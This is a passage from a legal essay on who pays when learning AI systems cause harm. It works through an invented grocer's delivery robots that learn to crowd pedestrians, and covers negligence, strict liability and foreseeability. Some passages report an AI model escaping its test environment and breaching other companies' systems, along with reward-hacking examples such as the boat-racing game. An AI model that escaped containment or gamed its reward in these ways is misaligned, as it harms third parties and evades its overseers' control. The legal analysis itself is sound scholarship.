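| Ignoring complaints and warning signs | Whoever receives them or holds the log | The signs are clear enough that a reasonable business would look into them |
| Failing to restore an earlier version | Whoever keeps the earlier versions | The defendant knows, or should know, that the system has become dangerous |

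A negligence claim can rest on choices the grocer made after the day of sale, whereas the American product claim depended almost entirely on that day. If the grocer was careful in the first month and careless in the fifth, the pedestrian only has to prove the later failure.

Restoring an earlier version also discards the useful things the fleet has learned, so a careful grocer might prefer to stop the nightly updates, slow the robots down and ask the maker for a fix. But it would be unreasonable for the grocer to see that near-contacts have more than quadrupled and send the robots out the next morning without taking any precautions.

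Leaving a system's learning switched off might also be careless. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group of lawyers, published a statement on how English law deals with harm from AI. *AI liability clarified* (Legal IT Insider, 2026) reports the statement's conclusion that professionals may be liable for using AI carelessly, and also for failing to use it when a competent colleague would have. A hospital that kept its diagnostic software fixed while competent hospitals let theirs adapt to new scanners might face a similar complaint.

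### The Hand formula

In January 1944 a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor, struck a tanker and sank with a cargo of flour. The employee in charge of it had been away for 21 hours. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner had been careless to leave it unattended, and he put the test as a piece of algebra. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

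B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident, and L is the loss if it happens. Few precautions remove a risk completely, so the comparison that matters is between the cost of the precaution and the expected loss it would have prevented.

For the grocer, monitoring would have cost 2,000 euros a year and cut the yearly chance of an injury from 10% to 4%. The loss from an injury is 60,000 euros. Monitoring would therefore have saved

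(0.10 − 0.04) × 60,000 = 3,600 euros a year

This is 1,600 euros more than the monitoring would have cost, so the grocer was careless to go without it. It doesn't matter that the grocer would have paid while strangers benefited, because the formula counts a euro lost by a pedestrian the same as a euro spent by a shop. This equal weighting is a large part of the formula's appeal.

The grocer will object that nobody had these figures before the accident, and it is right that a court shouldn't judge it by numbers that only came out at trial. If monitoring had cut the risk only to 7%, it would have saved 1,800 euros and the grocer would have been entitled to skip it. But a court looks at what a reasonable business would have estimated at the time, and a rough estimate is enough here. Someone who opened the log once a month would have seen the trend at a fraction of the cost of full monitoring.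 (In practice, English judges weigh these factors without the algebra, and American juries usually hear about a reasonable person instead of B, P and L.)

The pedestrian can make the same argument against the maker. The minimum passing distance from the design claim would have cut the yearly risk to about 2.2%, saving about 4,700 euros a year for this fleet alone.

The two precautions overlap, and each company may cite the other's as a reason for not taking its own. With the limit in place, monitoring could have saved at most about 1,300 euros a year, which is less than it cost. With monitoring in place, the limit would have saved only about 1,100 euros. A court should not excuse both companies on this basis. The grocer would need some reason to believe that the robots had a limit, and the maker's limit is probably worth having even if it saves only 1,100 euros per fleet, because the maker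 has to write it only once.

### Careless, but did it matter?

The pedestrian also has to show that the accident would not have happened if the grocer had taken care. Monitoring would have prevented about six in ten of the accidents in an unmonitored fleet. That is enough in England and the United States, where a claimant in a civil case has to prove that something is more likely than not, so the grocer owes the full 60,000 euros.

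This result depends on how much monitoring would have reduced the risk. Suppose it would have cut the risk from 10% to 6%. Leaving it out would still have been careless, because monitoring would have saved 2,400 euros a year and cost 2,000. But it would have prevented only four accidents in ten, so no pedestrian relying on these figures would get compensation, even though the business had been careless towards all of them.

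Herbosch argues that such problems also arise outside AI. They closely resemble those in medical malpractice, where a court often can't know whether proper treatment would have cured the patient. Some American states let patients claim for a lost chance of recovery, and the same approach here would give the pedestrian 40% of the loss, or 24,000 euros. English courts have rejected such claims for physical injury. Extending the idea to robots would be a sensible solution, but a court would need figures as clear as those in this invented case, and real deployers seldom have them.

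### The case for negligence

Negligence suits learning systems partly because the duty of reasonable care can require different precautions for different systems. A factory camera that adapts to new parts, an agent that keeps notes and a robot that retrains overnight don't all need the same ones. Henderson (2026), in the Boston College Law Review article *Rethinking Robot Liability*, makes this point against writers who want strict liability for all AI, noting that an AI-enabled treadmill doesn't pose the same risk as an AI demolition robot. Henderson also argues that negligence and product liability have a long record of dealing with new technologies, and that lawmakers can write specific statutes for activities that might cause a catastrophe.

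Henderson also argues that no current theory of tort law could justify different rules for harm done by AI and the same harm done by people. This argument is less convincing by itself, because tort law already has separate rules for wild animals and defective products and is not generally considered incoherent for it. The difficulty is finding something that all AI systems share and that would justify a separate rule, which brings the argument back to the treadmill. The argument is weaker against a narrower rule, such as one limited to heavy machines that keep learning in public places.

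Negligence law can also apply to anyone who contributed to the harm, whether or not they sold anything. Ramakrishnan lists several routes to injury that product liability may miss, including open-source releases, stolen model weights and models that a company uses only internally. The last of these led to harm in July 2026, when an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) recounts a Reuters report that OpenAI did not realise it was responsible until nearly a week later. OpenAI had not sold the model, but a court could still consider whether a reasonable company would have contained it better or noticed sooner.

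Negligence also does not make a careful innovator pay for harm that happens despite reasonable care. Ramakrishnan emphasizes benefits that go to people other than the developer and its customers. For example, a model that helps defend computer networks protects many people who never pay for it. If its developer had to pay for all the harm but could charge for only part of the benefit, it might hold back a system that society would be better off having. Under negligence, a court can count those benefits when it decides whether releasing the system was reasonable.

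In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that general rules such as negligence usually cope with new technology better than statutes written for it, because legislators have to guess where the technology is going. For example, a statute that defined learning as a change in a model's weights would not cover an agent that became dangerous through the notes it keeps. But general rules can have gaps too, and courts may need decades of lawsuits to fill them.

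### What would a reasonable deployer do?

Nobody has settled how much care a learning system requires. Drivers know roughly what a court will expect of them, because judges and juries have been deciding driving cases for over a century. But a grocer with a fleet of learning robots doesn't know whether to read their logs every day or every quarter, or how large a change in their behavior should worry it. This uncertainty hurts careful businesses as well as injured people, since a company can spend heavily on safety and still lose a negligence suit.

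Standards can fill much of this gap. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) explains that the EU AI Act's duties and related technical standards give judges a benchmark for deciding fault under national law. Rachum-Twaig's *Whose Robot Is It Anyway* proposes fixed levels of care for robots that use AI, which might include a duty to monitor, a built-in emergency brake, and continued support and patching. A designer, operator or user that failed to meet them would be liable. If they were met, the claimant could still try to prove some other fault under the ordinary rules.

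An industry could set itself an easy standard of care. If no grocer reads its logs, each can say that it did what everyone does. Judge Hand addressed this problem in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), where two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand held the owner responsible because a whole industry may be slow to adopt a precaution it plainly ought to take.

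### Proving carelessness

A clear standard is little use to someone who can't afford to prove a breach. The pedestrian lost 60,000 euros, and an expert might charge a large part of that to reconstruct five months of nightly updates. Ramakrishnan thinks that victims of egregious AI behaviour would usually find enough evidence eventually, but that the expense and uncertainty would lower their settlements and deter some from suing. Good experts may also be scarce, because many people with the necessary knowledge used to work at the leading AI companies, may still own shares in them, or depend on them for access to their models.

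Courts can sometimes infer carelessness from the accident itself, an inference lawyers call *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". In 1863, a barrel of flour fell from a Liverpool warehouse onto a man in the street. He couldn't show what had gone wrong inside, but the court held that barrels don't normally fall out of warehouses unless someone has been careless.

One traditional American version of res ipsa loquitur, the doctrine that allows negligence to be inferred from the accident itself, requires that the thing that caused the injury was under the defendant's exclusive control. That is hard to show for the robots, because the grocer ran them while the maker could update them. A newer version requires only that such accidents ordinarily result from carelessness by the class of people the defendant belongs to. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an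 appendix operation with an injured shoulder. California's Supreme Court allowed the inference against all the doctors and nurses who had been in charge of the patient, and left them to explain what had happened. A court could treat a maker and a deployer the same way.

Ramakrishnan would adapt the doctrine to AI so that a jury could find a developer careless without further evidence if its model had plainly malfunctioned. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful. A malfunction might mean behaviour that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it, or behaviour that violates a clear expectation of safety. The second description fits the robot better, because it knocked someone down without any real intent.

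The inference is more reliable when carelessness is common. Suppose half of all grocers monitor their fleets, and that an unmonitored fleet has a 10% chance of injuring someone each year, compared with 4% for a monitored one. About 71% of the accidents then come from grocers who did not monitor, so a jury that infers carelessness will usually be right. If nine in ten grocers monitor, the share falls to about 22% and the jury will usually be wrong. This is a good reason to let defendants rebut the inference, which a careful grocer can do easily by producing its monitoring records.

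Those records may make the inference unnecessary. Casey (2020), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, argues that modern machines log their accidents in such detail that the data often show who was at fault, and that drastic changes to liability law are therefore a mistake. The robots' log supports this, since it shows the near-contacts rising month by month, and the grocer's computers may well show that nobody opened the log. But this works only if somebody decided to record the relevant behaviour and the defendant keeps the records and hands them over.

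Courts can also reverse the burden of proof altogether. Germany's Federal Court of Justice did this for manufacturers in 1968, after a contaminated vaccine killed a farmer's hens. Once the farmer showed that the vaccine was defective, its maker had to prove that it had not been careless. The presumed fault that Koch and colleagues recommend for AI derives from the same idea, and it would put the burden of explaining a learned behavior on the companies that can look inside the system.

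### The EU directive that never became law

The EU nearly made some of these fixes by statute. In 2020 the European Parliament called for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems. The Commission took a milder approach on 28 September 2022, when it proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have kept claims based on fault but made them easier to prove. The directive would have covered any loss that national law compensates and any kind of victim, including companies, according to the European Commission's *Questions and answers* (2022). Its scope was much broader than that of the new product liability directive, which leaves out discrimination and purely financial loss.

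Article 3 would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, even before a lawsuit began. If a defendant in a claim for damages disobeyed such an order, the court would have presumed the breach of duty that the evidence was meant to prove. The defendant could have rebutted this presumption, according to the text on EU Monitor.

Article 4 would have let courts presume causation. *New EU liability rules on AI* (McCormick, 2022) explains that the claimant first had to show that the defendant had broken a duty of care directly intended to prevent the damage that occurred, unless the court already presumed a breach under article 3. If this fault was also reasonably likely to have influenced what the AI system did, the court would presume that it had. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only where causation was excessively difficult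 to prove.

In the robot case, the presumption would have mattered most in a country like Germany. German judges generally have to be convinced of a fact, and a six-in-ten chance that monitoring would have prevented the accident may not convince them. With the presumption, once the pedestrian proved that the grocer breached a duty to monitor, the grocer would have had to show that the robot would have crowded people anyway, and a four-in-ten chance falls well short of that.

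Verfassungsblog notes that the proposal did not define fault or specify what care an AI system requires, so the grocer could not have learned from it how often to read the log. It also would have required claimants to show that their claim was plausible before they could get the evidence, and some would have needed that evidence to show plausibility. A recital appeared to exclude harm caused by a person who had relied on an AI system's recommendation.

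Parliament suspended its work on the proposal until the EU had adopted the AI Act. In July 2024 the Commission sent a revised version. This version increased the responsibility of deployers, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*. Two months later, a study for Parliament suggested replacing the directive with a regulation on all software. On 11 February 2025, the Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, argued that the directive would have led to fragmented national rules, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025).

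The technology industry had been pressing for simpler rules, and on the day of the announcement US Vice-President JD Vance criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris. According to Verfassungsblog, this may have played a part, but the proposal was already in trouble. Some in Parliament wanted to keep it, but the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* records that the internal market committee called it premature and unnecessary in May 2025. The Commission approved the withdrawal in July and published it on 6 October 2025.

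Virkkunen's argument is odd, because without the directive the 27 member states keep their different rules on proving fault. It has some merit as a criticism of the text, since national courts could have read words like "plausible" and "excessively difficult" differently, but that was a reason to define those words better.

### If the grocer had read the log

Now suppose the grocer did everything right. It paid for the monitoring, someone checked the log every week, and the shop restored an earlier version when near-contacts started to rise. A robot knocked down the pedestrian anyway, as happens in 4% of years.

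The pedestrian would lose against the grocer. The remaining expected loss is 4% of 60,000, or 2,400 euros a year, and the formula doesn't require any further precaution that costs more than that, even one that would prevent every injury. The pedestrian could still sue the maker for leaving out a minimum distance. But if the maker had included one, the yearly chance of an injury would still be about 2.2%, and the person injured would have no negligence claim against anyone.

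In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne raises the problem that negligence may not be an adequate framework for AI agents if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to third parties. Porcaro believes that advanced AI does pose some risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully mitigate.

Defenders of negligence can reply that careful drivers also injure people, and that many legal systems leave those victims to rely on their own insurance unless someone was at fault. Henderson expects insurance markets to cover most of the losses that tort law doesn't. This reply is reasonable when people expose each other to similar risks, as drivers do. It is weaker for the pedestrian, who poses no comparable danger to the grocer's robots and gets nothing from their faster deliveries. Clearer standards and better evidence wouldn't help the pedestrian, because there is no carelessness to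 prove.

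## Strict liability for whoever operates the system

One way to compensate people injured by delivery robots is to make the grocer that runs them pay, even if it monitored them carefully. The grocer earns money from the deliveries, so the injuries they cause should count among its costs, like electricity and spare wheels. An old Latin maxim, *cuius commoda eius et incommoda*, puts the burdens of a thing on whoever enjoys its benefits. Some European countries already apply this kind of liability to cars, and they didn't need an analogy between cars and horses to do so.

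### Control and benefit

The European version of this idea comes mainly from *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), a report by the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies. The European Commission set up the group, whose sixteen members included Koch and Wendehorst.

The experts argued at length about whether a machine's owner or its producer should be strictly liable. As cars come to drive themselves, more accidents will result from faulty technology than from bad driving, which favors making the producer liable. But the owner still decides when, where and why the car goes out, and a producer would pass its insurance costs on to owners anyway. The experts settled on a new term, "operator", for the person who controls the risk of running the technology and benefits from running it. Control can range from merely switching a machine on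 to setting its next task.

A system may have two operators. The frontend operator mainly decides on its use and benefits from that use. The backend operator continuously defines its features and provides essential support. In the experts' example, the owner of a self-driving car decides whether to take it shopping. A company supplies navigation and updates the software through "supervised fleet machine learning", a form of post-release learning. The company also benefits, perhaps from the data or from usage-based fees.

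Strict liability would fall on whichever operator has more control over the risks. The experts did not use benefit to choose between operators, because benefit is hard to measure. They expected the frontend operator to have more control very often, but less often as systems become more autonomous and updating the system starts to matter more than starting it.

Strict liability would apply only to technology that typically operates outside private spaces and may cause significant harm, judged by how often harm is likely and how severe it could be. Technology would not qualify just because it is new. The experts had in mind objects above some minimum weight and speed, such as delivery robots. They would generally exclude surgical and factory robots, because these endanger few people, most of whom have other protection. But if a factory robot got out into the street and hit a passer-by, that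 person should not have to prove fault.

### When the maker runs the learning

Cursor, which retrains its models on users' reactions, is a clear example of a backend operator. But the experts' strict liability rule would not apply to it, because a code editor has no weight or speed.

Suppose instead that the robots' maker collected every customer's trips, retrained the driving software on its own servers and sent out a new version each night. The grocer would still choose the routes and could still turn the feature off. But only the maker could inspect or correct the learning, and pooling the data could spread the crowding habit to robots in towns where nobody had ever stepped aside for them. The maker would have more control over the danger, so it should pay.

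In the original case, the fleet retrains itself and the maker only has the ability to send updates. That ability gives the maker control under EU product liability law, but it may not make the maker a backend operator, because a backend operator has to define the system's features continuously. The grocer is therefore probably the liable operator, although the maker chose what the robots would be rewarded for as they learned.

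A pedestrian should not have to work out who had more control, because that could require the very evidence about servers and updates that strict liability is supposed to make unnecessary. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies suggested that legislators avoid this problem by naming the liable operator in advance. For highly automated cars, it could be the provider that enters the vehicle in the national register. Legislators would also need to revisit old defences, because some traffic laws excuse an "unavoidable event", and a habit that built up by three millimetres a night might seem unavoidable to an operator who never checked for it.

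### From several operators to one

The European Parliament endorsed the idea in October 2020, by 626 votes to 25 with 40 abstentions. Its resolution, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), included a draft regulation that would make all operators jointly and severally liable. A victim could collect the whole sum from any operator without arguing over how much control each had. The operators would then divide the sum among themselves according to their control over the risk.

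For AI systems on a list of high-risk types, operators could not escape liability by proving that they had been careful or that the system had acted autonomously. Only *force majeure*, an overwhelming outside event, would excuse them. Compensation for death or injury would be capped at two million euros. An injured person would have 30 years from the injury to claim, which avoids the problem that the product liability directive's ten-year limit creates for harmful behaviour that a system learns late.

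For systems not on the list, the draft presumed that the operator was at fault. The operator could rebut this presumption by showing that it had chosen a suitable system, put it into operation properly, monitored it and installed the available updates.

Parliament left the list blank for the Commission to fill in and review at least every six months. The resolution also proposed strict liability for an unassessed system that had repeatedly caused serious harm. If the Commission then listed the system, the listing would apply retroactively from the first proven incident. This would cover some systems that became dangerous through learning, but it would also surprise operators who had relied on the list. The draft's articles do not include this proposal.

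The draft also had a strange gap for makers. A backend operator that was also the producer would fall under product liability law instead, unless it was the only operator. A maker that retrained the grocer's robots from its own servers would therefore be liable only for a defect. If it ran the same robots itself, without the grocer, it would be strictly liable, even though it would have no more control over their learning.

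The Commission's milder alternative, the AI Liability Directive, was already being withdrawn when Parliament published a study calling again for strict liability. Bertolini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, praises the 2020 draft for requiring neither fault nor a defect but criticises its joint liability. He imagines a driver with a bionic arm who leaves the road and dies. The driver may have made a mistake, the arm may have misread a nerve signal, or someone may have serviced it badly. Joint liability makes sense if a court knows that each defendant is answerable for the accident, but here it may not know that about any of them. If merely being an operator were enough for liability, every operator would have to insure against the whole loss, and several businesses would be buying cover for the same accident.

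Bertolini proposes making a single operator liable for each system. The operator would normally be the last in contact with the victim among the businesses that controlled the system and used it to provide a product or service. It would pay first and claim from the others afterwards. He prefers a variant because it uses the EU AI Act's own categories. Under it, the provider (roughly the maker) and the deployer would each be strictly liable for their own professional activity. Someone hurt while using a product would claim from the company whose name is on it, while someone hurt by a system that another business was using would claim from that business.

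This rule is easy to apply, since the pedestrian only has to find out whose deliveries the robot was making. But the grocer has to pay first even if the maker runs all the learning, so much depends on whether the grocer can recover the money. The study also allows for the provider and deployer to be jointly liable as extra protection, which weakens its objection to the 2020 draft.

Experts do not all favour a separate strict liability rule. Koch and colleagues thought full strict liability for AI in general went too far, and Henderson rejects any special rule for AI. Bertolini therefore overstates the support for a separate rule by calling it unanimous.

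### AI as an abnormally dangerous activity

American courts could reach a similar result without a new statute. They already impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil wants them to treat developing the most advanced ("frontier") AI systems the same way.

Weil's main argument is that negligence law largely ignores whether an activity was worth the risk in the first place. If he runs someone over in his SUV, a court will ask whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. In an AI case, a court will probably ask whether the developer carried out the usual tests and pay little attention to whether it should have released the system at all. Since nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe, a developer could follow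 every accepted practice and still create a serious danger. Weil would hold the developer liable anyway, and would add punitive damages where a small accident revealed the risk of an uninsurable catastrophe.

Weil's argument is weaker for a feature like the robots' learning, because turning it on is a separate decision. A court can easily ask whether a reasonable grocer would have turned it on without a plan for checking the results. The argument applies better when learning is so central to a system that the only way to avoid the risk is not to run the system.

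Porcaro uses cybersecurity to make the case for strict liability. By late July 2026, the OpenAI model that escaped from its test environment had caused at least four breaches. He suggests that the company hosting a model and the person using it could be jointly liable for such harm, so juries would not have to decide what good safeguards look like. He concedes that courts have traditionally based strict liability on physical injury and property damage, so it would be hard to apply to stolen data.

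Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, argues for applying the doctrine to AI partly because its creators admit that they do not know what it can do. Courts often use six factors from the Restatement (Second) of Torts:

- how high the risk is
- how serious the harm is likely to be
- whether reasonable care could eliminate the risk
- how common the activity is
- whether it suits the place
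- whether its value to the community outweighs the danger

The delivery robots would probably fail this test. A robot can break someone's hip, but it can't cause destruction on the scale of an explosion. A minimum passing distance would also prevent most of the injuries, whereas dynamite remains seriously dangerous however carefully people handle it. A frontier model that can break into computer networks fits the third factor much better, but the harm it does is often purely financial. Applying strict liability to either system would extend the doctrine far beyond explosives.

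### The machine as an employee

Under vicarious liability, also called *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer") in America, employers have to pay for wrongs that their employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. In *AI Entities as AI Agents*, Lior (2020) proposes applying this rule to AI. An AI system is "judgment-proof", meaning that it owns nothing with which to pay damages, so Lior argues that its principal, the person or company it works for, should pay. Lior also argues that the principal is best placed to prevent accidents, insure against them and decide how much to use the system, whereas the victim can do little to avoid being hurt.

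Lior's analogy does not make it easier to choose between the grocer and the maker. She recognises that a system may have several principals, and the robots could plausibly have two, since they deliver shopping for the grocer while following goals the maker set.

Another difficulty is that employers usually aren't liable for harm an employee causes on a "frolic", meaning while pursuing the employee's own business. Vladeck's *Machines Without Principals* (2014) suggests that HAL, the computer that kills most of its spaceship's crew in the film *2001*, may have stopped being anyone's agent by defying its instructions so completely. Learned habits rarely involve that kind of defiance. The robots crowd people because it gets the groceries there sooner, and a courier who shoves past pedestrians to finish a round early is still at work.

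Vicarious liability normally also requires that the employee did something wrong, and a machine can't be careless in the ordinary sense. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies reached no final conclusion on this, but leaned towards judging a machine by the standard for a human doing the same job. Under that standard, it would be misconduct for a surgical robot to make a cut twice as long as a surgeon would have made. Once machines prevent harm better than people do, a machine should be compared with similar technology on the market that the operator could be expected to use.

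By the human standard, the robot misbehaved if a careful courier would have kept further away. Later, when most delivery robots are safer than couriers, the pedestrian could compare it with a rival model that keeps a fixed minimum distance. But if the robot moved exactly as a good courier would have and the pedestrian tripped over it, there is no misconduct and the grocer does not pay, whereas a strictly liable operator would have to.

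The experts also wanted liability for machines to match each country's existing rules on employers' liability for employees. In Germany, an employer can avoid liability by proving that it chose and supervised the employee carefully, so a German grocer that monitored its robots well might avoid liability too.

### Where to draw the line

In *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Bertolini and Episcopo (2021) object that "artificial intelligence and other emerging technologies" is far too broad a category for one set of liability rules. Some AI, such as an artificial limb designed to obey its wearer, isn't meant to be autonomous, and not every system learns or modifies itself. They would regulate one class of application at a time, as the law already does with drones and self-driving cars. In their view, dividing everything into high and low risk without clear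 criteria brings back the one-size-fits-all approach that the expert group had rejected.

Weight and speed are rough criteria, although the experts gave no figures. The criticism applies more strongly to Parliament's draft, which defined high risk as a significant potential to cause harm "in a manner that is random and goes beyond what can reasonably be expected". A grocer might not be able to tell from that definition whether it needed to be on the list.

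Bertolini adopted the AI Act's high-risk category in his 2025 study, but he admits that it has its own problems. Two industrial robots may do similar work and both use AI to avoid obstacles, yet only one may count as high-risk because the law requires an outside body to certify it. He accepts the category for consistency but wants someone to confirm a system's classification before a case reaches court. He would also leave lower-risk systems out of the special regime, since a category for all remaining systems might include even a smart toothbrush.

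Learning does not by itself make a system dangerous enough for strict liability. A thermostat can learn for years without hurting anybody. The experts' test treats robots the same whether learning is on or off, which is sensible for the severity of injuries, since a heavy robot can break someone's leg even with fixed software. But learning mainly affects how likely an injury is, and it can do so long after the system has been classified. The test's bigger weakness is in dealing with software that has no physical body. An agent that learns to empty bank accounts can harm more people than a delivery robot, but the strict liability the experts had in mind typically covers only physical harm.

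### The robot case and the grocer's claim against the maker

Whether the grocer owes the 60,000 euros depends on the rule, and under some rules on whether it monitored the fleet.

| Rule | Grocer never read the log | Grocer monitored carefully |
|---|---|---|
| Operator liability as proposed by the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies | Pays | Pays |
| Parliament's 2020 draft, robots on the list | Pays | Pays |
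| Parliament's 2020 draft, robots not on the list | Pays, because it cannot prove that it monitored them | Probably does not pay |
| Bertolini's rule, if the robots count as high-risk | Pays | Pays |
| Abnormally dangerous activity | Probably does not pay | Probably does not pay |
| Vicarious liability | Pays if a careful courier would have kept further away | Usually the same, but may escape in a country like Germany |

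Under strict liability, the pedestrian must still prove that the robot caused the injury. The experts discussed a retailer's delivery robot that injures a pedestrian for reasons nobody can establish. The retailer might have missed an update or overloaded the robot, teenagers might have jumped on it, or a tile might have fallen off a roof. If the causes the retailer is responsible for are together much more likely than the others, the experts would require the retailer to prove that none of them led to the injury. In the grocer's case, the robot's log should make it unnecessary to shift the burden of proof in this way.

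Once the grocer has paid and the pedestrian has received full compensation, Parliament's draft would let the grocer claim against the maker for a defective product. The grocer would have to prove the defect, but it is better equipped to do so than the pedestrian was, because it has the log and can show that the maker set no minimum passing distance.

It should not recover everything, because it ignored the log for five months. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies would generally make each business bear its own share at this stage. No rule fixes the shares, but one rough method is to compare how much risk each could have removed. The maker's limit would have cut the yearly chance of an injury by 7.8 percentage points, and the grocer's monitoring would have cut it by 6. The maker's share would then be

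7.8 ÷ (7.8 + 6) ≈ 57%

or about 34,000 euros, leaving the grocer with 26,000. If the grocer had monitored the robots carefully, it would have a good argument for recovering the full 60,000.

A large maker can insist on a clause in the sale contract that stops a small grocer from claiming anything back. Parliament only asked the Commission to consider whether the EU needed rules against such clauses. The grocer also loses out if the maker has gone bankrupt.

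If the robots had no defect and both companies had been careful, the pedestrian would still receive 60,000 euros under the experts' rule, but the grocer could not recover that money from anyone else.

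## Is behaviour learned from the environment foreseeable?

The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies proposed an operator rule under which the grocer would be liable even if nobody could have foreseen what its robots would learn. Most claims are harder to win. In negligence, and usually in an American claim for defective design, a company is liable only for foreseeable harm. A company whose system has learned dangerous behaviour from its environment will therefore argue that the behaviour was unforeseeable.

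Whether this defence works depends on what, exactly, somebody had to see coming. (English animal law depends instead on what a keeper actually knew of an animal's traits, and the EU's defence for undiscoverable defects on what anyone could have discovered.)

### The kind of harm, not its exact course

One evening in November 1958, Post Office workmen in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended during a tea break, with a tent over it and lit paraffin lamps around it. Two boys, aged eight and ten, took one of the lamps to explore. The younger boy stumbled over it and knocked it into the manhole, where the paraffin vaporised and exploded. He was severely burned.

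In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a boy was burned when a lamp caused an explosion. The Scottish courts rejected his claim because experts agreed that nobody would have expected an explosion, but the House of Lords reversed them. Lord Reid reasoned that burns were what one would fear if a child got hold of a lamp. The lamp was "a known source of danger", so it was no defence that it had "behaved in an unpredictable way". It also did not matter that the burns were worse than anyone would have predicted. A defendant escapes liability only if the harm differs in kind from what was foreseeable.

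Courts can describe the kind of harm quite broadly. The Law Gazette's *Jolley v Sutton London Borough Council* reports a case from 2000 about a rotten boat abandoned beside a block of council flats for over two years. Two teenagers propped it up with a car jack to repair it, and it fell on one of them, causing serious spinal injuries. The council accepted that it should have removed the boat because children might fall through the planking. According to ScotWays' summary, the House of Lords extended the council's duty to the more serious accident. *Jolley* also establishes that foreseeability requires no fixed degree of probability. The accident wasn't particularly likely, but the council would have saved nothing by leaving the boat there.

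*Doughty v Turner* shows a limit to this generous approach. Factory workers accidentally knocked an asbestos cement cover into a bath of molten chemicals, which erupted shortly afterwards and burned a man nearby. His lawyers argued that a splash was foreseeable and that the eruption was only a worse splash. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument because nobody at the time supposed that the cover was unsafe in the bath. The judgment, published by BAILII, quotes Lord Simonds's remark from an earlier case that "even a fool is wise" after the event.

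American courts mostly reach similar results by considering whether the harm came from one of the risks that made the defendant's conduct careless.

### How broadly to describe the danger

Someone in the maker's or the grocer's position could have described the danger from the robots in at least three ways:

- A delivery robot may hit a pedestrian.
- A robot that learns from its trips, and scores well for getting through sooner, may learn to pass people too closely.
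- This fleet will cut its passing distance from 0.8 metres to 0.3 over five months.

Whether the accident was foreseeable depends on how broadly the court describes it. Under the broadest description, a robot hit someone, which everybody foresees may happen. The narrowest description includes the exact figures, which nobody could have foreseen, so it would always let the defendants argue that the accident was unforeseeable. *Hughes* rules out the narrowest description because the figures are only details of how the accident happened.

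A court should reject an argument that the maker might base on *Doughty*, that a collision caused by a faulty sensor is like the splash anyone would expect, while one caused by a learned habit is like the eruption. In *Doughty*, the cover was dangerous because of a reaction that nobody knew about, but makers of learning systems know that their products change. The injury is also the same in either collision, because a heavy machine has knocked somebody over.

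The pedestrian can't win the claim on the broadest description alone, because they also have to show that a reasonable company would have done something differently. The risk that a robot will hit someone is a reason to fit good brakes, but not to limit what the robot may learn or to look at its log. To show that the maker should have taken those steps, the pedestrian needs the middle description, so the practical question is whether the maker should have thought of it.

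The developer probably should have foreseen how the delivery robot would behave. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of a California bill, recounts a well-known example from Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic. He was developing a system that taught itself to play a boat-racing video game and earned points as it went. The system learned to drive in circles, hit other boats and catch fire because this scored more points than winning the race. Engineers who reward a delivery robot for getting through sooner, among people who tend to step aside, have good reason to consider what else it might do to earn that reward.

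### Unforeseeable by nature?

Rachum-Twaig argues in *Whose Robot Is It Anyway* that robots using AI produce unforeseeable outcomes "by definition". If designers could predict every choice a machine would have to make, they could write the choices down in advance and wouldn't need AI. They can add some fixed rules, such as one against killing people, but if they added enough to make everything predictable, the machine would no longer be learning.

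He accepts the distinction in *Hughes*, though he doesn't cite the case. If a self-driving car runs a red light for reasons nobody can explain, the resulting injuries are still foreseeable. But he claims that as the technology advances, even the kinds of harm will often be unforeseeable, because a sufficiently capable robot could cause almost any kind. A court would then have to either excuse everyone or declare everything foreseeable, in which case the foreseeability requirement would no longer limit liability. He thinks the Hand formula has the same problem, since a company that can't predict what its robot will do can't estimate the probability of harm, its size or the value of a precaution.

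Part of this argument is true only because of how Rachum-Twaig uses the word "AI". He reserves it for programs that inherently act in ways people can't explain or foresee, and he considers self-driving cars a poor example because they have narrow goals and operate under strict rules. A delivery robot is much more like a self-driving car than like the open-ended machines he means. His examples of new harms also weaken his argument, because it is hard to call harms unforeseeable when he has already described them in print. They include a home-security robot that mistakes a family member for a burglar and locks them in, and an assistant that passes on its owner's medical details.

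But some learned harms would be of a new kind. Suppose the grocer's robots learned to skip houses where nobody answers the door, and burglars watched the robots to find empty houses. The company might never have considered burglary, even if it had thought hard about collisions.

Cofone (2018), in *Servers and Waiters*, treats unpredictability as a matter of degree. He places AI systems on a scale from tools to people, with animals and children in between, and uses a system's position to find the closest existing legal category. People are rarely responsible for what they can't foresee, so a system's predictability should help decide whether its programmer or its owner is liable for harm it causes. He distinguishes predictability from agency, which he defines as a system's own ability to respond to legal incentives. He thinks no AI has this ability yet, but if one did, the important issue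 would be how much control people had over it.

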